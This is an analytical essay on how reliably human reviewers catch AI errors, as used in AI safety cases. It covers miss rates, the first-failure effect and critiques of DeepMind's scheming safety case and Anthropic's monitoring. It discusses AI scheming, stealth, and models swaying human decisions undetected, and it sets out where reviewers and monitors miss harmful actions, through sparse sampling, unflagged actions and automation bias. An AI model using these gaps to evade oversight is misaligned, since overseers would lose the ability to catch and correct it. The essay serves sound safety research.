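# Unexpected failures and the reliability of human oversight in AI safety cases

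## What does a safety case assume about the people who check an AI's work?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars long before anyone wrote one for artificial intelligence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and note that two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now include them in their safety frameworks. For an AI system, the argument often rests partly on the assumption that when the AI makes a serious error, as it sometimes will, someone whose job is to check its work will notice and stop it. Whether that assumption is sound depends on how well people catch rare errors that nobody has told them to expect.

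Unlike a list of good practices, a safety case has to reach a conclusion about outcomes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective (what would count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. Readers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The objective can be numerical, as in an illustrative sketch where Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million.

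Writers commonly build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts (such as test results), and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself using software tools, to maintain its customer records. The top claim of the safety case is that the agent will not destroy records when the company uses it. Two smaller claims support this one. The first is that the agent seldom issues a destructive command, and the second is that an employee who sees every command before it runs will stop the destructive ones. The second is an oversight claim, which is a claim in a safety case that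 people will notice and stop a specified kind of error. The evidence might be a log of the agent's test runs and a trial in which employees caught 95 of 100 destructive commands. The argument is that if the agent issues few destructive commands and employees stop most of them, very few will do damage.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, which the case must answer. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that the drone might meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for instance that an employee has already let a destructive command through.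 An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that whoever scored the trial counted late catches as catches. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the employees caught 95 of 100 commands in the trial, but it does not follow that they will catch 95 of 100 at work.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, requires the writer to resolve each defeater, or doubt about the case, either by showing that it does not apply or by changing the system or the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that an unresolved defeater does not invalidate the case, but marks a place that needs more evidence or a better argument.

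However, one unresolved doubt can lower confidence in a safety case considerably. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. If six parts reach that level but the seventh, an oversight claim, reaches only 80%, confidence in the whole falls to about 77%.

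### Three forms of human oversight

In this section, a reviewer is any person who checks an AI system's outputs or actions before, during or after they take effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour calls for it. The paper judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough to make it effective.

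The most direct way to check an agent's work is to have a person approve each action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the sequence: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Commercial tools already work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets a person approve, edit or reject individual tool calls (instructions from the agent to other software). Approval comes early enough to prevent harm. But a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns, while a person who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details. The reviewer is also often the person who gave the agent the job and wants it done.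 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

Organisations can save effort by having people review only a random sample of outputs, or only those flagged as suspicious by an automated monitor that scans everything. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. People then read a small fraction of the traffic and can give each item more time. But no person sees an error that the monitor fails to flag or that the sample leaves out, and a flagged action may already have taken effect unless the software holds it back.

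In an audit, reviewers check records of an AI's work on a schedule, after the work is done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied tutors who read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. Audits help an organisation correct a system before it repeats an error, but they cannot undo an email or a payment that has already been sent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls review after the fact insufficient on its own where irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk.

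In practice people mix these forms. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers restricted the agents beforehand, planned tasks with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of the human oversight itself.

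### How the miss rate enters the risk sum

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions a month, and a reviewer has to approve each one before it runs. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the agent proposes 10 harmful actions a month on average. That 1 in 10,000 is the error rate, the proportion of the AI's outputs or actions that are wrong, and it doesn't measure the reviewer's performance.

When the reviewer stops a harmful action, that is a hit. When the reviewer lets one through, that is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer fails to notice. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is then

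actions × error rate × miss rate.

A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions has a miss rate of 5%, and one who catches half has a miss rate of 50%.

| | Catches 95% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a month | 10 | 10 |
| Hits | 9.5 | 5 |
| Misses | 0.5 | 5 |
| Misses over a year | 6 | 60 |

The catch rate has roughly halved, but harm has grown tenfold because it is proportional to the miss rate. A fall from 99% to 90% would also multiply harm by ten, even though both rates are high. If harmful actions arise independently of one another, the better reviewer would miss nothing in about 60% of months, compared with fewer than 1% of months for the weaker reviewer.

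A reviewer's accuracy matters less when they see only part of the work. Suppose an AI takes 10 harmful actions a month, and a monitor flags 8 of them and holds them for review. A reviewer who catches 95% of those stops 7.6, so 2.4 get through. A reviewer who catches half stops 4, so 6 get through. The weaker reviewer lets through two and a half times as many harmful actions, compared with ten times as many if both reviewed everything, because the 2 unflagged actions get through either way. With no monitor and a random sample of 5%, a reviewer would see one harmful action every two months on average. Such sampling can help estimate the error rate, but it stops almost nothing.

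Reviewers can also raise false alarms by marking correct outputs as errors. If the reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions also stops 1% of the harmless ones, that makes about 1,000 false alarms a month against 9.5 harmful actions caught, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the stopped actions is harmful. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer could miss nothing by rejecting every action, which would make the agent useless. Accuracy alone can also mislead, since a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and catches no harmful actions.

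*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, to separate two influences on these numbers. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive. The miss rate can rise because errors have become harder to see or because the reviewer has become more reluctant to call something an error.

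### How a test of reviewers differs from their daily work

Supporting an oversight claim with evidence requires measuring the miss rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor can work through a checklist, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have been trained, but an organisation could pass without anyone ever catching an error. The alternative is an empirical test, in which people monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and override wrong outputs.

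Such a test measures the reviewers' miss rate under test conditions, but the safety case depends on their miss rate at work. External validity is how far a test result holds in the setting where it will be used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a question of whether a causal relationship holds when persons, settings, treatments and outcomes change, and lists short artificial tasks among the threats. That threat applies here, since Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the controlled studies of oversight as using mostly artificial verification tasks. If reviewers miss 5% in the test and 50% at work, the safety case understates the monthly harm by a factor of ten, even though every figure in its evidence is accurate. A test can also overstate the miss rate, because recruits with no stake in the result may check less carefully than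 professionals do. But three common features of tests tend to understate it.

Testers have a practical reason for all three. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of the agent's actions, a harmful one turns up about once in 55 hours of checking. A two-hour session at the real error rate would cover 360 actions and most likely contain no errors. To score reviewers on 100 harmful actions, testers would need a million actions, or ten months of the agent's output. So they add errors and shorten the session, and they usually explain the task.

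Forewarning is anything in a test that leads reviewers to expect an error, including instructions, practice trials and earlier errors. A person who knows that errors are present looks for them, whereas a reviewer at work must first suspect that something is wrong. Wording the instructions carefully solves only part of the problem, because the first error a participant notices is itself a warning. In a test with 20 errors, perhaps only one comes as a surprise. Suppose people miss that one half the time and each later one 5% of the time, a pattern that researchers call the first-failure effect. The average miss rate would then be about 7%, which would hide the 50% rate that matters for a rare failure. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly warns that test results may not carry over to real use if an AI model recognises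 the test and acts on that knowledge.

Exposure is how long a person has worked with a system, and how many correct outputs they have seen, before an error appears. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry, describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. A test volunteer may have used the system for only minutes and seen little of that reliability, while an employee may have approved thousands of correct actions in a row. A short test may also end before tiredness sets in. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the way people get worse at detecting a rare signal the longer they watch for it.

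Errors are also far more common in most tests than at work, which could lower the miss rate in tests even for reviewers who have had no warning and plenty of exposure. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of errors and wrongly stops 1% of correct outputs. About 96% of the reviewer's objections will be justified if one output in five is wrong, but fewer than 1% will be if one in 10,000 is wrong. A reviewer whose objections nearly always prove groundless has good reason to raise fewer of them, and will then miss more real errors. This may be one cause of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it appears rarely.

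## Which AI safety arguments rely on human reviewers, and what evidence do they give?

If we don't know how often human reviewers miss problems, some safety arguments are weakened more than others. An argument that uses human review as one of several safeguards may still hold without it. But the conclusion of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 depends on how well people oversee AI.

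### Google DeepMind's comparison with employees

The safety case, by Phuong and colleagues, covers use of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It addresses scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argue that even if Gemini had such goals, it would lack the skills to cause severe harm.

One safety argument for Gemini, which uses test results as evidence, is that the model lacks at least one of two skills a scheming AI would need to cause severe harm. These skills are stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which means knowing about its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge.

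The claim about stealth relies on a comparison with employees. In their safety case, Phuong and colleagues assume that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and that oversight of AI will work at least as well as oversight of employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people, and stops AI just as reliably, an AI would have to be as stealthy as those people to do serious damage. But if reviewers miss more of an AI's harmful actions than of an employee's, a less stealthy AI could do the same damage, and Gemini's low scores on the stealth tests would be less reassuring.

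Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six assessors each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Each began by reading the safety case alone and noting concerns. Two then checked its logic claim by claim, taking separate branches and criticising each other's work. The team also built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. The assessors tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the bias of developers who write their own safety cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

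DeepMind labelled the evidence for its claim about employees "threat modelling and examples", but the assessors found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They called this an "intuitive analogy" and concluded that DeepMind had asserted its baseline for human oversight without demonstrating it.

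Their counter-case against the oversight assumption has five grounds:

- The safety case barely describes the oversight. It does not define reviewers' roles, who can approve an action, how quickly anyone would intervene or how they would shut the system down.
- The claim about employees lacks evidence, and past accidents count against it.
- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster and produce more than people can realistically review, they may write code that reviewers cannot follow, and many copies of one model can share the same flaw.
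- Companies will probably oversee AI less closely than the comparison supposes, because review slows work down and because trust grows with use.
- Reviewers are prone to automation bias, time pressure and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent warnings.

The last two grounds are the most directly relevant to the share of errors reviewers would miss, but the assessors support them with general reasoning and do not estimate that share.

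The assessors mainly cite two past accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do great damage, without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

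These cases refute the word "cannot" in DeepMind's claim about employees, though the second does so less clearly because Knight Capital's loss falls short of severe harm, which the assessors defined as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. Two accidents also cannot establish a miss rate, which would require knowing how many faulty changes the same checks had stopped.

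DeepMind's own tests included one measurement of people, in which models swayed human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. The assessors consider it more a test of persuasion than of stealth, and it did not measure how often DeepMind's staff miss errors. Still, the result fits poorly with the assumption that oversight would stop any AI less stealthy than the stealthiest humans.

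Phuong and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. The defeaters they list for their own case include that companies may oversee AI less strictly than they oversee people, especially when there is a lot of AI-written code to review, and that AI may act too fast for human oversight. They call the defeaters important but maintain that the safety case will hold in the near future. The assessors object that DeepMind neither quantifies the remaining risk nor explains why it is acceptable.

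The assessors could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is demanding for an exploratory paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

### Replacing the assumption with a detection rate

Barrett, Bloomfield and four other authors later built a safety case that drops the comparison with employees, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). It concerns a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write software for them. The main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm from the agent over three months is below 1 in 10,000. A single death or a loss of more than $10 million would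 count as unacceptable. The safety case allots a quarter of the permitted risk, 1 in 40,000, to scheming.

RobotCorp's safety case originally used DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. RobotCorp later withdrew the assumption because it didn't specify a quantity, and no measurement could count for or against it. "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", RobotCorp wrote. The assumption remains in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that readers can see what changed.

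The new claim is that "Code oversight prevents or detects harmful code before merge", meaning before the code becomes part of the product. The checks must stop at least a proportion E of harmful changes, with a false alarm rate that the developers can work with. Testers would measure this proportion with seeded errors, which they add deliberately to see how many the checks catch. This means the claim can be tested and found false, unlike the assumption it replaced.

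The paper does not yet give a value for E, but an example shows how one might be derived. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent submits a dangerous change within the three months, and that the robot's physical safety devices fail to contain 1 dangerous change in 10. With no checks on the code, the chance of harm would be 1 in 1,000. To reduce it to 1 in 40,000, the checks would have to catch at least 39 of every 40 dangerous changes, so E would have to be at least 97.5%. If they caught only half, the risk would be 1 in 2,000, or 20 times the limit. This calculation assumes that a dangerous change missed by the code checks is no more likely than any other to get past the physical devices.

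E describes the whole checking process, not just the people in it. It does not assume that a reviewer can outwit the agent, and it relies heavily on automated tools that the agent cannot alter. Two people review any change that affects safety. The engineer who instructed the agent cannot be the reviewing engineer, and reviewers do not at first see the agent's explanation of the change. E concedes that these rules protect reviewers from influence but do not prevent them from missing things.

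They propose a trial with two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the agent's explanations. It would compare how many faults each group finds and test whether reviewers find fewer the longer they work. That would produce the kind of evidence that DeepMind's safety case lacked. But the definition of E doesn't require testers to keep the seeded errors secret from reviewers, and reviewers who are forewarned could do better in testing than they would at work.

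None of this testing has happened. The safety case lists the evidence for the code checks as "to be gathered", and it is meant to justify funding more work, not using the agent. Two of its authors also assessed DeepMind's safety case, so the decision to withdraw the assumption follows from that assessment and is not independent confirmation of it.

### An assumed success rate in READY

Putting a number on human review does not mean that anyone has measured it. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a method for finding the cheapest amount of human review that lets an AI agent reach a target level of reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried it on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question from patient records and stated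 how confident they were. Under READY, answers above a chosen level of confidence go through automatically and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × clinicians' success rate).

The experiment supplied every quantity except the share of referred answers that clinicians would resolve correctly. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a share of 90%, because clinicians did not review all the answers that the method would have sent them. For the system based on Claude Sonnet 5, the method sent 29.6% of answers to clinicians and accepted 70.4%, of which about 83.8% were right. Correct accepted answers therefore made up 59.0% of all answers, and the assumed 90% rate added another 26.6%, for a reliability of 85.6%. If clinicians resolved only half of their cases correctly, reliability would fall to about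 74%, below the target of 76%.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reached the target. They also calculated the lowest clinician success rate at which each system would still qualify, and this rate varied widely.

| AI system | Answers sent to clinicians | Reliability if clinicians succeed 90% of the time | Lowest clinician success rate needed |
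|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, although one did so only by sending every answer to a clinician. Five would still qualify if the true success rate were 75%, and none would if it were 65%.

In this study, READY therefore openly assumes that reviewers are usually right. Anyone who later measures how often the clinicians are right can compare the result with the last column of the table. The method can also use measured review outcomes instead of the assumption, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend a cautious lower estimate when the measurement is uncertain. They add that the reviewers' success rate may change with the confidence threshold, because the answers sent for review may be harder than average.

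Even a measured success rate from this setting would show little about rare failures. The systems got between a quarter and a third of the questions wrong in the half of the cases used to set the thresholds, and the method sends the least confident answers to people. A clinician checking those answers would expect errors and find them regularly.

### Human review among other safeguards

Anthropic's risk reports rely less on any single safeguard. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues estimated a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In a later report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 "does not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" of this kind.

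METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report and set out the general claims behind it, three of which concern the model itself. Anthropic claims that its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, that its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Claude Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. If these claims hold, a high miss rate among reviewers would weaken the argument but not defeat it. However, the claims are not fully independent of human review, because the assessment drew partly on monitoring of how people used the model.

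The safeguards in Anthropic's report include informal monitoring by employees during ordinary work, checks on proposed code changes, automated monitoring, security monitoring and ways for outside users to report problems. According to the newsletter savvymonk, Anthropic acknowledges that it made only a modest effort to check whether human reports of bad behaviour are reliable, and that it has not tested the whole monitoring system from end to end.

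That gap affects how reassuring a lack of reports is. Suppose a model misbehaves three times. If employees notice and report each incident with a probability of 90%, the chance that nobody reports anything is 1 in 1,000. If the probability is 20%, the chance is about a half. Anthropic would therefore need to know the miss rate to tell whether a lack of reports is strong or weak evidence against misbehavior.

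In Anthropic's report of August 2026, automated monitors do most of the searching. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, they check records of the company's internal AI use after the event. Software then filters out false alarms, and researchers manually review the remaining trajectories, about 50 a week, each a record of an agent's work on a task. That is few enough to read with care, but researchers can judge only what the software passes on, and the monitors sample some kinds of traffic at rates of 0.2% or less.

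At a sampling rate of 0.2%, even a perfect reviewer would catch only about 1 in 500 harmful actions. Low sampling rates are better suited to finding repeated behaviour. If a model did the same thing 1,000 times, there would be about an 86% chance of sampling it at least once. A reviewer would still have to recognise the behaviour as harmful, and the blog includes no figure for how often the researchers do.

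Anthropic concedes in a report that its monitoring does not cover all use of its agents. In the same report, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic also disclosed that a faulty setting had kept some contractors' traffic from reaching a reviewer, as The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

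Outside evaluators have tested monitoring software more directly than they have tested human reviewers. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, and found weaknesses. The researcher tested whether the software raises a flag, but not whether a person who reads the flagged record judges it correctly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

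Outsiders may struggle to check such assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that covers AI that automates research, and noted that the argument relied substantially on evidence that is not public. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about it, but most readers do not have that opportunity.

Other documents mention human review, or could come to need it, without claiming how well it works. The illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a system in which a member of staff receives flagged violations. Its evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and a report from outside testers, but no test of that person's judgement. It can omit such a test because its main argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its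 tests, similarly sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below a threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before its next regular round of testing will too. This kind of argument does not need a miss rate for human reviewers while the model lacks the capability. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and if those include human review, the reviewers' miss rate starts to matter.

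### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, but it sets no maximum miss rate for overseers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...", which the article calls automation bias.

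This requirement concerns awareness, and a person who knows about automation bias can still overlook an error. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss 4%, but if they tend to overlook the same ones, the figure could be close to 20%.

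Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not the accuracy of the people who oversee it. A provider might therefore satisfy both articles without finding out how many errors those people miss.

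## Do people miss the first failure more often than later ones?

The first-failure effect is the tendency to miss a first failure more often than later ones, or to respond to it more slowly. A test's average miss rate can hide this effect. Researchers have looked for it in pilots, drivers and students running a simulated life-support system. Most results support it, but its size varies widely, and in one set of pilot data it disappears.

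### Pilots in flight simulators

A researcher can surprise a pilot only about once, so experiments on surprise tend to yield little data. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 papers that reported how often pilots missed an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway, a warning light or a mistaken instruction from air traffic control. It included a study only if the event happened once per pilot or very seldom, and nobody had trained the pilots for it or hinted at it. Every event was clear enough that a pilot who expected it and looked in the right place could have seen it.

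Pilots missed 32% of the events overall, including 48% of the first events they encountered and 29% of later ones. The gap was larger for events outside the window and absent for events inside the cockpit.

| Where the event appeared | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

If a test contains ten events outside the window and only one is the pilot's first, the pilot would miss about 26% of the ten on average at these rates, roughly half the rate for the first. The gap could be wider in a test with many errors, because later events in the pooled studies were also rare, and the pilots who missed 23% of them had met only a few failures.

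The cockpit figures suggest that being first does not always make a failure harder to catch. Hooey and colleagues think that pilots carry expectations from real flying into the simulator. Events on the instrument panel are much more common in ordinary flying than events outside, so the first one in an experiment does not surprise pilots much. If they are right, people catch a failure more easily when they have come to expect that kind of failure, at work or in the test. A reviewer who often corrects an AI's wrong dates might catch the first wrong date in a test as readily as the tenth, but still overlook the first customer the AI invented. Even so, the pilots missed 41% of cockpit events, both first and later ones.

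Some errors may be hard to catch with or without a warning. Pilots missed 69% of controllers' mistaken instructions when they received them only as text, and 38% when they also heard them. They missed 85% of the text instructions that they could have followed but should not have, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway, and 54% of the impossible ones, such as a climb to an altitude below their own. Reviewers of AI output often face errors of the first, more plausible kind.

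*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) analysed largely the same studies and distinguished truly surprising events from merely unexpected ones. An event is truly surprising if it is the first or only failure a pilot meets, for example on the last landing of an otherwise uneventful series. It is merely unexpected if the pilot has already met another failure, perhaps in a different system.

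They explain the difference with a model of where people look. Four things guide a pilot's eyes in the model:

- salience, or how much something stands out
- effort, or how far the eyes have to move to reach it
- expectancy, or how often the pilot expects something to change there
- value, or how much it matters to the task.

A computer simulation moves an imaginary eye around the cockpit twice a second according to these influences. If the eye does not land on the event within 7.5 seconds, the simulation counts a miss. Wickens and colleagues set expectancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0 for a truly surprising event and 0.2 for an unexpected one.

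Across six conditions, the simulated miss rates correlated with the real ones at 0.73, and each was within 14 percentage points of the real rate. But the model underestimated the first-failure effect. The real gap between miss rates for first and later failures was about 2.7 times the simulated gap. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because until it happens a person may not realise that failure is possible. Another explanation they suggest is that the comparison between first and later events was uneven.

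The unevenness comes from a display called a highway in the sky, which draws the route on the instrument panel as a path through the air and keeps pilots looking inside the cockpit. Pilots used it more often in the studies of first failures. They missed 55% of first events outside the window with the display and 33% without it. Comparing that 33% with the 23% missed for later events gives a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 27. The 10-point gap is a rough figure because some of the later events may also have involved the display, in which case the gap without it would be larger.

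Because the data are pooled and only a few of the studies supplied both first and later events, the comparison is mostly between different pilots in different experiments, who may also have differed in experience or workload. The figures for location are even less reliable. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project, reports the same 50% and 23% for outside events. But it also reports that pilots missed outside events more often than cockpit events, while the other two papers report the reverse. The exception for cockpit events therefore deserves less weight than the gap between first and later outside events. The three papers share most of their data, so their agreement on that gap is not a replication.

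Many of the pilots flew alone, and Hooey and colleagues presume that a two-person crew would miss less. That is a good reason not to apply the 48% figure to airlines, but a weaker reason to discount it for AI oversight, where one person often approves an agent's actions alone. The data also all come from simulators, so they don't show how pilots behave in real emergencies. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots eventually noticed the problem, so they could not calculate a miss rate from the reports.

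### The same failure as a first or a second

A fairer comparison is between people who face the same kind of failure at the same point but differ in whether they have experienced one before. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) made this comparison in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs before accepting the repair.

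Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned the students to four groups, and every group's session ended with a wrong diagnosis. Two groups had seen only correct diagnoses until then, 5 in one group and 20 in the other. The other two groups had seen the same numbers of correct diagnoses, but had also seen a wrong one at the start.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier failure: accepted the wrong diagnosis | One earlier failure: accepted the wrong diagnosis |
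|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had never seen the aid fail were about four times as likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Because chance decided who met an early failure, the result avoids the main weakness of the pilot data. But only 11 students made the error, and nearly all of the gap comes from the groups that saw 5 correct diagnoses. After 20, it was 3 students against 2. Perhaps the benefit of an early failure wears off as correct answers accumulate, or perhaps the numbers are too small to show anything. It would be useful to know which, since an AI reviewer may see thousands of correct outputs between errors. (Time on watch can also affect detection, a separate influence that Molloy and Parasuraman investigated in 1996.)

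*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the researchers told all the students the aid was reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to check every diagnosis before confirming it. A fifth of those who had never seen the aid fail still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Because every group heard this warning, the experiment cannot show how much worse people would do without it.

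Skipped checks explain only about half of the errors. Six of the 11 students did not check all the readings they needed. The other five did, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the actual flow was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

In an earlier experiment, 18 students accepted a diagnostic aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they did when the diagnosis was correct. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right files before approving an action is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer took in their contents.

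The kind of failure also matters. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people an aid for a similar control task and let it work perfectly for several trials. Then, unexpectedly, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. People without advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People know they have to work out the answer themselves when advice disappears, but wrong advice can look just like right advice. This suggests that overseeing AI is closer to the case of wrong advice, because an AI that makes a mistake usually still gives an answer. The experiment covered only the first failure, so it does not show whether people would have handled a second one better.

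### Drivers who take back control

Driving experiments mostly measure how quickly people respond, not how often they miss. In a typical study, a car drives itself until a takeover signal or a hazard appears, and researchers time the driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In studies that compared a first takeover with a second, drivers were about one second faster the second time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in one second.

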